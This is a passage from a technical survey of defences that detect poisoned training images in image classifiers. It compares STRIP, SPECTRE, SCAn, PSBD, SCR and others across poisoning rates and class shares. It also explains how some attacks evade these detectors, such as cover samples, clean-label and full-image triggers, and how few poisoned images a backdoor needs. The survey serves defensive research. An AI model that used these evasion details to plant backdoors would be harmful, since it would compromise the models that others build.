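On CIFAR-10 with BadNets or WaNet, dropout at a certain rate changed about 80% of predictions on clean images, mostly to the target class, but hardly any on poisoned images. Li and colleagues explain this by a "neuron bias" towards the target class, which determines the prediction when dropout removes the details of an ordinary object. On Tiny ImageNet, most of the clean images whose predictions changed moved to some other class, so the bias is not necessarily towards the attacker's target.

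The threshold would flag a quarter of the clean training images if they scored like the validation images. The measured FPR was lower, between 4% and 22%. The network is probably more confident on images it was trained on, so altering those images can lower the predicted probability by more.

The next table gives TPR, then FPR, on GTSRB. The poisoning rate was 1% for Adap-Blend and 10% for the other attacks. ISSBA hides a different invisible pattern in each image.

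| Attack | PSBD | STRIP | SCALE-UP | Cognitive Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.7% / 20.2% | 99.9% / 9.6% | 100% / 34.4% | 91.1% / 19.3% |
| Blended | 91.0% / 20.7% | 89.7% / 9.3% | 28.6% / 33.7% | 46.2% / 19.9% |
| Trojan | 95.2% / 21.2% | 63.9% / 9.6% | 11.3% / 34.5% | 96.7% / 19.4% |
| ISSBA | 99.9% / 21.1% | 72.5% / 9.2% | 58.4% / 33.9% | 70.5% / 19.7% |
| WaNet | 99.6% / 11.5% | 3.7% / 10.9% | 12.9% / 30.6% | 3.1% / 18.2% |
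| Adap-Blend | 89.9% / 19.4% | 0.4% / 9.4% | 7.1% / 33.2% | 2.8% / 15.8% |

PSBD's higher TPR is partly due to a looser threshold, since its FPR is about twice STRIP's in most rows. The looser threshold can't explain PSBD's higher TPR in the last two rows, where the other three detectors flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones.

### Why the class share matters less

As with RPP, none of these methods uses the poisoned share of a class in its score. More poison can change a score only by changing the network or, for STRIP, the pool of images to overlay, so the ranking need not reverse when that share passes one half.

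Two of the tests above suggest that these detectors can work even when most of a class is poisoned. Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 100,000 images. If those 5,000 images joined a class with 500 genuine ones, the class was 91% poisoned. Cognitive Distillation had an AUROC of 1.000 against BadNets in that test. In the GTSRB tests, the target was class 0, the rare 20 km/h sign, with about 200 genuine images and 3,900 poisoned ones. PSBD found at least 91% of the poisoned images in every attack at that poisoning rate.

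Li and colleagues also ran spectral signatures and SPECTRE on the same GTSRB data. At the 10% rate, spectral signatures found 47.6% of the poison and SPECTRE found 52.4% under all six attacks. These identical results fit a rule that removes half of every class. Half of class 0 is about 2,050 images, or 52.4% of the poison, so SPECTRE must have removed only poisoned images from that class. Spectral signatures found about 190 fewer, which is roughly the number of clean images in the class. It apparently removed every clean image first, as the two-group model predicts. SPECTRE did not show this reversal, although a robust covariance estimate should follow the poisoned majority. It missed nearly half of the poison only because it had reached its removal limit.

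One of those six attacks was listed as "label-consistent", meaning clean-label. It cannot have been clean-label at this poisoning rate, because the class had only about 200 genuine images.

### What the sweeps found

Huang and colleagues tested the widest range of poisoning rates in this group of methods, poisoning 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% of CIFAR-10. In a dirty-label attack, poisoned images then make up 9%, 20%, 33%, 43% and 50% of the target class. The AUROC of Cognitive Distillation stayed high for most attacks, but at poisoning rates above 5% it fell slightly for the blended attack, WaNet, and two attacks that restyle the whole image, DFST and Smooth. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and ABL were much more sensitive to the rate, and STRIP was less sensitive than those three.

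The results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are expected of methods that compare images within a class. The small drop for Cognitive Distillation is harder to explain. With more poisoned examples, a network may learn to use more of a large trigger, which would make the mask bigger, but other full-image triggers showed no such drop. The sweep stops when half of the target class is poisoned, so it doesn't test a poisoned majority.

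Zhao and Lao varied the poisoning rate for one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, altering 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the target class (1% to 4% of the dataset). UltraClean found 95.8%, 97.3%, 97.1% and 98.6% of the poisoned images, so the number it missed stayed between 21 and 44 while the total grew from 500 to 2,000. The defender apparently knew the target class in these tests, because the 98.6% matches the result of a test in which the defender did know it. When UltraClean searched the whole dataset at the highest rate, it found 97.4%.

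The PSBD paper covers only two rates for most attacks, 5% and 10%, which is too few to establish a trend.

### How the rate still matters

If the network hasn't learned the trigger properly, altering a poisoned image affects the prediction in much the same way as altering a clean one. Huang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate until the attacks began to fail, and detection got worse for Cognitive Distillation and the other methods. UltraClean had the same problem with a nearly transparent Trojan trigger whose ASR was only 9.4%. It removed 30% of the data but only 32% of the poison, hardly better than chance.

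A backdoor that weak does little harm, but a somewhat stronger one can be both usable and hard to detect. Zhao and Lao added 148 images with a faint striped pattern to a GTSRB subset of 4,772 images, which gave an ASR of 51.5%. UltraClean removed 30% of the dataset, which included only 39.9% of the poisoned images, and STRIP's entropies for poisoned and clean images mostly overlapped. On CIFAR-10, where the striped attack had an ASR above 90%, STRIP's AUROC was 0.817. Retraining on the filtered GTSRB subset still cut the ASR to 1.9%, even though 89 poisoned images remained, perhaps because the backdoor was already weak. Clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.5%.

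The poisoning rate can also shift a threshold that the defender computes from the suspect data. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned images both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the poisoned mean is 3 lower. The defender calculates the mean and standard deviation of all the scores together, and flags every image that scores more than one standard deviation below the mean. More poison lowers this mean and raises this standard deviation, both of which lower the threshold.

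| Global rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 14% |
| 10% | 91% | 5% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 38% | 0.05% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row, so a sweep that reports only AUROC, like the one for Cognitive Distillation, would not show the problem. The decline depends on the global poisoning rate rather than the class share, so it is mild at the rates most attackers would use.

PSBD avoids this by taking its threshold from clean images, but it uses the suspect data to choose the dropout rate. If clean training and validation images have the same shift ratio σ_c, and poisoned images have a ratio σ_b, then the difference that PSBD maximises is

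σ_c − [(1 − r)σ_c + rσ_b] = r(σ_c − σ_b).

With σ_c = 0.8 and σ_b = 0, this is 0.08 at a poisoning rate of 10% but 0.008 at 1%. The validation set in the CIFAR-10 tests had 2,500 images, so sampling error alone is about 0.005 to 0.008. PSBD nevertheless found 98.2% of the poisoned images in the Adap-Blend attack at 1%. Aiming for a shift ratio of 0.8 on clean images may be enough to find a workable dropout rate. The FPR in the Adap-Blend test was 18.4%, so PSBD flagged about 9,100 clean images along with 491 poisoned ones.

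UltraClean removes a fixed fraction of the dataset, so its precision is even lower when poison is rare. Zhao and Lao added 400 hidden-trigger images to more than a million ImageNet images, a rate of about 0.04%. Removing 5% of the dataset caught 353 of them but discarded over 50,000 clean images. Removing 1% caught 229 and lowered the ASR from 48% to 9.2%.

### Triggers that react like ordinary features

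STRIP assumes that the trigger still works after blending. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 for DFST, Smooth and Nashville (which uses a photo filter as its trigger). A change in colour or texture across the whole image probably doesn't survive blending with an image that lacks it. STRIP also failed against the hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned training images don't contain the trigger. UltraClean did better there because the attack relies on small, carefully computed pixel changes, which denoising disrupts.

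Cover samples defeat several of these detectors in a different way. WaNet's cover samples make the network respond only to the exact warp. Blending or brightening the image probably disturbs that warp, so the prediction changes. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, STRIP detected 5% of WaNet's poisoned images. When Huang and colleagues used the WaNet warp, apparently without cover samples, STRIP's AUROC was 0.850.

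A source-specific trigger such as TaCT's should cause similar problems for these detectors. Overlaying another image can hide the source object even if the trigger stays visible, so the prediction changes as it would for a clean image. Cognitive Distillation's mask would have to keep enough of the source object as well as the trigger, so the mask would be larger. Gao and colleagues limit their central argument to triggers that work on any image.

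Clean images can also look poisoned when a single feature determines the prediction. Huang and colleagues applied Cognitive Distillation to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, without adding any poison. Among the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for the gender classifier, the most over-represented attributes were blond hair and heavy makeup. The network had learned a shortcut from the data, much as it would learn a trigger, and a defender who deleted these images would remove mostly photographs of blond people wearing makeup. This is a practical form of the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues raised, since the score measures how little of an image the network needs, whether or not an attacker added the feature it relies on.

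## Many detectors compared in one setup

In most of the experiments so far, a method's developers chose the attacks, the network and the poisoning rate themselves. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran nine detectors on the same datasets, with 9% to 91% of the target class poisoned. One of the nine is their own method, so its results call for the same caution as any developer's, but the other eight are useful to compare because they were tested on the same data.

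### How SCR works

SCR is short for semantic counterfactual residualization. Images in one class differ for many innocent reasons, and these differences can hide a trigger's effect on the representation. SCR tries to subtract them first. It needs some verified clean images of each class, 30 by default, which serve as references:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, and compute a representation h for every training image and every reference.
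2. For each training image, find the mixture of references with the same label that comes closest to it. The weights αⱼ minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², where no weight is negative and they add up to 1. The λ term spreads the weight over several references.
3. Subtract the mixture. The remainder, r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, is the residual.
4. In each class, fit the residuals with two Gaussian groups. Fix the mean of one group at zero and estimate the mean u of the other.
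5. Compare the length of u across classes. Flag a class if its length is above the median by more than 10 times the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread.
6. In a flagged class, score each image by the component of its residual along u, and flag the image if the score is above a threshold.

A dark photograph of a dog on grass is roughly a mixture of dark dog photographs and photographs of dogs on grass, so little of it remains after step 3. No reference contains the trigger, so the trigger's effect should stay in the residual. Poisoned images that share a trigger should also be shifted in the same direction, and step 4 looks for this shared direction.

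SCR fixes one group at zero, so the references define what is clean, whichever group is larger. None of its rules therefore reverse when poisoned images become the majority.

The threshold in step 6 also comes from the references. Each reference gets a residual from the other references in its class, and the threshold is

τ = s̄ + t·σ̂·√(1 + 1/m),

where s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the m reference scores, and t is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. In theory, about 1% of the clean images in a flagged class score above it.

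### Nine detectors, thirty tests

Yang and colleagues compared the detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of 500 images) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 500 images), using a ResNet-18 network. They kept only attacks with a success rate above 80%, which left twelve on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They ran every test ten times and gave each detector that needs clean images the same 30 clean images per class.

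Four of the detectors are new here. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between neuron activations by comparing them with those from clean images of each class. SAM-Beatrix applies the same test to a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that strengthens the activations related to the backdoor. FLARE combines activations from several layers and searches for the subspace that best separates poisoned from clean images. AGPD, from *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), uses the directions of gradients with respect to an image's activations. These directions are spread differently in a class that contains poisoned images.

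Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE, which whitens representations before looking for outliers, an advantage over the other detectors by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images.

Each cell in the next table gives the average TPR, then the average FPR, except in the last column, which gives the number of failed tests. Yang and colleagues treat a test as a failure if the detector found less than 80% of the poisoned images.

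| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Failures in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0 |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 7 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 11 |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 12 |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 12 |
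| SCAn | 40.0% / 0% | 65.9% / 0% | 65.7% / 0% | 13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 16 |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 17 |

SPECTRE's average FPR of 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is probably too high because of a misprint. In the other tests, SPECTRE removed exactly as many images as there were poisoned ones, so it removed one clean image for every poisoned image it missed. If it did the same against COMBAT, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, its FPR should be 3.29%, but the published figure is 32.90%. Correcting this figure lowers the average to 0.6%.

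Few individual tests came close to the averages. Confusion Training found none of the poison in six tests and at least 77% in each of the other 24. Since it flags images only in classes that it suspects, a TPR of zero probably means that it suspected the wrong class. One of the six zeros was against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. Confusion Training's developers reported a TPR of 96.2% against that attack, and Lin and colleagues measured 86.7% when they compared Confusion Training with RPP. These results suggest that the zero comes from this particular setup rather than a general weakness, although the poisoning rates may also have differed.

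Unlike the other comparison, Lin and colleagues' includes Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. On balanced CIFAR-10, Narcissus evaded most of the older detectors. Spectral signatures detected 12.1% of its poisoned images, activation clustering 9.3%, ABL 1.8% and Confusion Training 22.1%. ASSET detected 92.1%, with a false positive rate of 4.3%.

Cover samples account for many of the failures in the thirty tests. Three attacks (WaNet, TaCT and Adap-Blend) used them, in nine tests across the three datasets. Beatrix failed in all nine and FLARE in eight. In the 21 tests without cover samples, Beatrix failed seven times and FLARE nine. PSBD's results also depended on whether the poisoned images were correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 90% of the poisoned images in all eight dirty-label attacks but no more than 14% in three of the four clean-label attacks.

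### The same results by class share

Yang and colleagues report the poisoned share of the target class only for clean-label attacks, but for the other attacks it can be calculated from the poisoning rate and the class sizes. At a 1% poisoning rate, poisoned images make up 9% of the target class in CIFAR-10, 50% in CIFAR-100 and 67% in Tiny ImageNet. Sorting the thirty tests by this share shows a pattern for SCAn and SPECTRE that is not visible in the averages.

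The last column gives the TPR of a defender who removes images from the target class at random. SPECTRE removed m images from a class with m poisoned and n clean ones. Removing m images at random would, on average, remove a fraction m/(m + n) of the poisoned images, which equals their share of the class.

| Class share | Tests | SCAn found the class | SPECTRE, TPR | Random removal, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
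| 9–10% | 8 | 1 | 83–100% | 9–10% |
| 17–29% | 2 | 0 | 89–92% | 17–29% |
| 33–38% | 5 | 3 | 54–95% | 33–38% |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 17–93% | 50% |
| 67% | 5 | 5 | 51–82% | 67% |
| 83% | 3 | 3 | 82–83% | 83% |
| 91% | 1 | 1 | 91% | 91% |

SCAn needs a large poisoned share. It identified the infected class in one test out of ten when the share was below a third, and in 16 out of 20 when it was a third or more, including all nine tests where it was above half.

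SCAn's statistic shows why the class share matters so much. If an infected class has m poisoned and n clean images, splitting it into those two groups improves the fit by an amount J, which is proportional to mn/(m + n) for a given distance between the groups. Splitting a clean class of n images also improves the fit a little, roughly in proportion to n. SCAn compares each class with the median class, which is clean, and the ratio of the two improvements is roughly proportional to m/(m + n), the class share.

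The four failures where poisoned images made up a third or more of the target class were against TaCT, Adap-Blend (twice) and BAAT, a clean-label attack whose trigger is an attribute of the pictured object. SCAn was designed to catch TaCT but missed it on all three datasets, where TaCT images made up 17% to 33% of the target class. The original GTSRB tests used about 780 attack images, which would be 28% of even a large class and 80% of a small one. SCAn's early success against TaCT may therefore be partly due to GTSRB's small classes.

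Once SCAn found the right class, it separated poisoned images from clean ones with a TPR of at least 90% and an FPR that rounds to zero. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' original results. It also suggests a problem with the version of SCAn used in the PiDAn study, which flagged clean GTSRB images more often than poisoned ones.

SPECTRE shows the opposite pattern. With BadNets at a global rate of 1%, it found 94.8% of the poison on CIFAR-10 but only 50.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's target class had about 1,000 poisoned and 500 clean images, and SPECTRE removed 1,000 in total. Since only 500 were clean, any 1,000 removed from the class would include at least 500 poisoned images, and SPECTRE caught 508. Its FPR was only 0.50%, but that amounts to about 492 clean images, nearly all of those in the class. SPECTRE had ranked the clean images as more suspicious than the poisoned ones,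 as the theory predicts when the robust covariance estimate follows a poisoned majority.

A high TPR can hide the same failure. Against FTrojan, which places its trigger in the image's frequencies, SPECTRE found 90.7% of the poison on Tiny ImageNet at a 5% poisoning rate, but it also removed about 465 of the 500 clean images in the class. Removing the same number of images from that class at random would have found 90.9% of the poison.

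Two attacks used the same 1% rate on all three datasets, so they show most directly how the class share affects the result. BPP reduces the number of colours in an image and uses the resulting texture as its trigger.

| Dataset | Class share | SPECTRE, blended | SPECTRE, BPP | SCAn, blended | SCAn, BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% | wrong class |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 20.2% | 93.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
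| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 50.8% | 82.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

With the blended attack, SPECTRE does worse than random removal once half of the class is poisoned. With BPP, however, it still ranked the poisoned images better than chance at 67%. SPECTRE also avoided the reversal in Li and colleagues' GTSRB tests, where about 95% of the target class was poisoned. A poisoned majority therefore makes the reversal likely but not certain. One possible reason for the exceptions is that a robust estimate can fit the more compact group instead of the larger one, so it would still treat the poisoned images as outliers if they were more spread out. Neither study measured this.

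*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, which weren't among the nine detectors, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with five runs per setting. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, where half of the target class is poisoned, both failed even though the backdoor worked. Activation clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs, probably because it judges clusters by size, so a class that splits evenly looks clean. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, activation clustering's TPR was at least 99.5% at every rate. This dataset has only two classes, so most of the target class is still clean even at 10%.

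### What SCR's parts contribute

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images at every class share. Yang and colleagues replaced its steps one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives average TPR, then FPR.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtract the average of all references | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0% | 44.4% / 0% |
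| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0% | 65.6% / 0% |
| Subtract the single nearest reference | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Score by the size of the residual | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0% | 25.5% / 0% |
| Check every class, not just flagged ones | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Simpler subtraction seems to do worse mainly because it misses the infected class altogether. Subtracting only the nearest reference gave a TPR and an FPR of exactly zero on two datasets, so it flagged no class. Subtracting the average reference gave a TPR of 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. This is four ninths, as it would be if the method found all the poison in four of the nine attacks and none in the other five.

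The last row is more worrying because the threshold flagged about half of the clean images, when it should flag about 1% of those in any class it examines. Yang and colleagues explain that the direction u is fitted to the training images and not to the references, so the training images score high along it even in a clean class. As with RPP, training on the inspected images but not on the references may widen the gap in scores further. SCR's low FPR therefore depends on flagging very few classes. It flagged no classes on any of the three datasets before they were poisoned.

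SCR may discard many of the clean images in an infected class. Its average FPR on Tiny ImageNet amounts to about 230 clean images, or 46% of a class if they all come from the target class. On the same assumption, the figures are about 42% for CIFAR-100 and 19% for CIFAR-10.

In some runs, SCR probably flagged clean images from classes other than the target. Under TaCT on CIFAR-100, it flagged about 490 clean images, almost as many as the target class contains. If these had all come from the target class, a network retrained without them would hardly recognise that class, yet the average accuracy on the target class across the nine attacks was 86.3%.

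The retraining results allow a comparison with a perfect filter and with random removal of the same number of images from each class.

| Dataset and images removed | Clean accuracy, all classes | Clean accuracy, target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all poison and nothing else | 94.9% | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SCR | 94.6% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
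| CIFAR-100, all poison and nothing else | 74.6% | 89.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SCR | 74.8% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 74.3% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all poison and nothing else | 63.0% | 88.2% | 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SCR | 63.1% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, random | 62.9% | 67.6% | 59.6% |

SCR's mistakes lower accuracy on the target class by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points compared with a perfect filter. Overall accuracy doesn't show the loss because the target is one class among many. SCR's ASR is even lower than the perfect filter's. This is consistent with the loss of genuine target-class examples, since a network trained on fewer of them predicts that class less often, including for triggered images.

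Yang and colleagues also varied the network and the number of reference images. With four networks, the average TPR stayed above 98.9% and the average FPR at or below 2.0%. Detection got worse with very few references, and the TPR levelled off at about 30 per class. That is only 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and it would be 30,000 for the full ILSVRC2012.

### BackdoorBench

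Large-scale shared comparisons of backdoor defences began with BackdoorBench. In the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe 8,000 pairings of attack and defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, with poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The nine defences include activation clustering, spectral signatures, ABL and DBD. Most of the others repair a trained network instead of looking for poisoned images.

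After a defence, the ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate. In some cases it rose and then collapsed, so a higher rate made the defence work better. Repeating the tests with five random seeds gave the same curves, except for ABL, whose results at low rates varied widely between runs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to ABL isolating a fixed 1% of the images, because the share of poison in the isolated images was unstable at those rates.

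BackdoorBench keeps each method's settings the same at every poisoning rate, which is realistic but limits what some methods can achieve. Spectral signatures could remove at most about 15% of a class, as in the PiDAn study. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, even a perfect ranking would remove only 1,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. A rising ASR in these tests can therefore come from the removal limit, a worse ranking, or a stronger attack.

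Wu and colleagues also counted how often a network forgot a training image, meaning that it classified the image correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. Networks often forgot poisoned images more than clean ones at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, but often forgot them less than clean ones at 5% and 10%. This is a problem for detectors that rely on the network learning poisoned images quickly and firmly, because the network may do neither at low rates.

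The tests on the full ImageNet covered only two attacks, without defences and at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. This rate was chosen so that the poisoned images would not greatly outnumber the clean ones in the target class.

### Which rates researchers choose

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. About 5% of the papers used a rate of 0.5%, and 10% used a rate of 20%. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K (also called ILSVRC2012).

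Experiments usually poison 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10, which leaves clean images in the majority in the target class. Methods such as SPECTRE work best under this condition. A detector's success at 5% therefore depends partly on the dataset having ten classes, which is easy to miss from these experiments alone.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 15 of the defences themselves, at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They averaged the results over five attacks and four networks and concluded that robustness declines as the rate rises. But the averages combine defences that look for poisoned images or triggered inputs with defences that change the network or the way it trains. On CIFAR-100, only the first group gets steadily worse as the rate rises.

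| ASR after defence, CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41% | 64% | 80% | 95% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 56% | 66% | 80% | 95% |
| Metasift | 8% | 23% | 48% | 68% |
| SCALE-UP | 49% | 62% | 78% | 84% |
| BadExpert | 67% | 74% | 88% | 99% |
| Average of these five | 44% | 58% | 75% | 88% |
| Average of five methods that change the network or its training | 30% | 32% | 20% | 25% |

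Incompatibility clustering is Jin and colleagues' method, and Metasift searches the training set for a clean subset. BadExpert, like SCALE-UP, checks the inputs to a trained network. The last row is the average for NAD, I-BAU, PDB, CBD and Trap and Replace, which produced results at every poisoning rate and kept clean accuracy above 38%. It leaves out a sixth method, AIBD, which had a low ASR but a clean accuracy of about 3%.

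Part of the rise in the first group comes from the backdoor itself, which is usually stronger with more poisoned examples, but Abad and colleagues give the ASR without a defence only as an average over the rates, about 74%. At a rate of 20%, most of these detectors may have had no effect. Even at 0.5%, the class share is 33%, so the tests give little evidence about the low shares at which SPECTRE did well.

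The last row drops between 1% and 5% because Narcissus is no longer in the average, not because the defences improved. Narcissus was one of the hardest attacks for some of these methods to stop. As a clean-label attack, it cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% exclude it.

Metasift looks like the best of the detectors, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 9% and 13% even without poison, which is too low for the network to be useful. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates some of them. In ten repetitions of a BadNets attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

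### ImageNet-1K

Metasift seems to do far better on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100. Its ASR was between 0.1% and 1.4% at every poisoning rate, with a clean accuracy of about 71%, and Abad and colleagues call it the only defence that works at this scale. The contrast is suspicious. Their undefended vision transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of training, reached 82% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which suggests that the networks started from publicly available weights. If so, they were already accurate and free of the backdoor, and Metasift only had to select a subset of the training data that left them mostly unchanged. Training the networks from scratch would show whether this explains the result.

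Spectral signatures left an ASR of 84% to 98% at poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%, with a clean accuracy of 14% to 16%. The run at 20% produced no result. Abad and colleagues attribute the general failure on ImageNet-1K to its high resolution and varied images. For a method that compares images within a class, the number of classes is a simpler explanation. Because ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, the target class is 83% poisoned at a rate of 0.5% and 98% poisoned at 5%. The two-group model predicts that spectral signatures will then remove clean images first.

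That explanation can't be complete, because clean accuracy was 0.1% even when the data contained no poison. Random guessing among a thousand classes would do as well, so something else in the setup must have failed. Incompatibility clustering and two other methods did not finish within ten hours. These experiments are good evidence that existing code does not transfer easily to ImageNet-1K, but much weaker evidence about how well the underlying ideas would work there.

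None of the tests covers the range of poisoning rates that an attacker would plausibly use. The lowest rate that Abad and colleagues tested is five times the rate at which half of an ImageNet-1K class is poisoned.

### Missing conditions

Yang and colleagues tested neither GTSRB nor the full ILSVRC2012, and SCR would have difficulty with both. Thirty reference images are 15% of a GTSRB class with 200 images, and someone would have to verify them without using up the rare signs the network needs for training. In ILSVRC2012, SCR would have to leave nearly all of the 999 clean classes unflagged. Each class it flags by mistake could lose about half its images, so ten such mistakes could remove more than 6,000.

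SCR also assumes a single target class. It looks for classes that differ from the median, judging each difference against the spread across classes, and an attacker who poisons several classes increases that spread. A few extra targets would change it little in a dataset with 200 classes, but three or four might matter in CIFAR-10, which has ten. Yang and colleagues list attacks with several targets as future work.

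All the comparisons use poison that the experimenters planted, mostly with published attack code. This lets them calculate TPR and FPR, but the tests are skewed towards the kinds of trigger researchers already know. Image collections scraped from the web are a more realistic place to look for unknown poison. Huang and colleagues, in their work on CLIP, point out that poisoning 0.01% of such data can be enough for an almost perfect attack. A detector could flag suspicious images in such a collection, but because nobody knows which images are actually poisoned, someone would have to inspect the flagged images by hand to learn even its precision.

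## Retraining experiments: what missed and wrongly removed images cost

After flagging suspicious images, a defender usually deletes them and trains a new model on the rest. TPR and FPR don't directly measure the new model's ASR, which depends on how many poisoned images remain, or its accuracy, which depends on which clean images were removed.

### The same TPR leaves more poison at higher rates

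In a training set of N images with a global poisoning rate of r, a detector misses

(1 − TPR)·r·N

poisoned images. If the TPR stays the same, this number grows in proportion to the rate. The table works it out for 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10.

| Global rate | Poisoned images | Missed at 90% TPR | TPR needed to miss no more than 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 0% |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 85% |
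| 5% | 2,500 | 250 | 97% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.25% |

The last column uses 75 because *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) planted a very effective BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10 with about that many images.

At a 10% poisoning rate and a TPR of 90%, the defender retrains on 45,500 images, of which 500 are poisoned. This is much like an undefended attack at a 1.1% poisoning rate, if the missed images are typical of the poisoned images. Dey and Islam's results with Confident Learning suggested that they may be worse than typical.

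At the poisoning rates researchers usually test, undefended attacks use much more poison than they need. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white 3 × 3 square on 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The ASR was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 tests, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. A detector that caught three-quarters of the poison at the 20% rate would leave 400 poisoned images, as many as the 5% attack used. The models were simple (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest). The attack still worked at 5%, the lowest rate tested, so the tests don't show where it begins to fail.

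### How many poisoned images are enough

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a patch of a few white pixels, deleted a random fraction of the poisoned images, and retrained from scratch. The backdoor remained even after they deleted 80% of the poisoned images, which left only 100. Removing every poisoned image does work. In *IBD-PSC* (2024), retraining after detection with a TPR of 100% brought the ASR below 0.5% for three attacks on CIFAR-10.

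Attacks on small datasets need even fewer poisoned images. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) used 59 poisoned images to attack a face-recognition dataset of 4,921. With 30, the ASR was still 95.4%, so a detector that found half the poisoned images would have done little to stop the attack.

These numbers vary greatly with the type of trigger. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (*DATAELIXIR*, 2023) filtered data with several detectors at a 10% poisoning rate and retrained on the filtered data. The table gives the approximate number of poisoned images left by spectral signatures, calculated from its TPR in those tests.

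| Trigger | Tiny ImageNet, poisoned images left | Tiny ImageNet, ASR | CIFAR-10, poisoned images left | CIFAR-10, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 550 | 99.5% | 990 | 98.0% |
| Blended | 590 | 7.8% | 100 | 57.4% |
| WaNet | 590 | 5.8% | 2,620 | 87.6% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the detector had almost the same TPR against all three attacks, about 94%, and removed almost no clean images. Yet the BadNets backdoor survived intact while the other two mostly disappeared. (The clean images were only about 5% of the target class, so this is another exception to the reversal that the two-group model predicts.)

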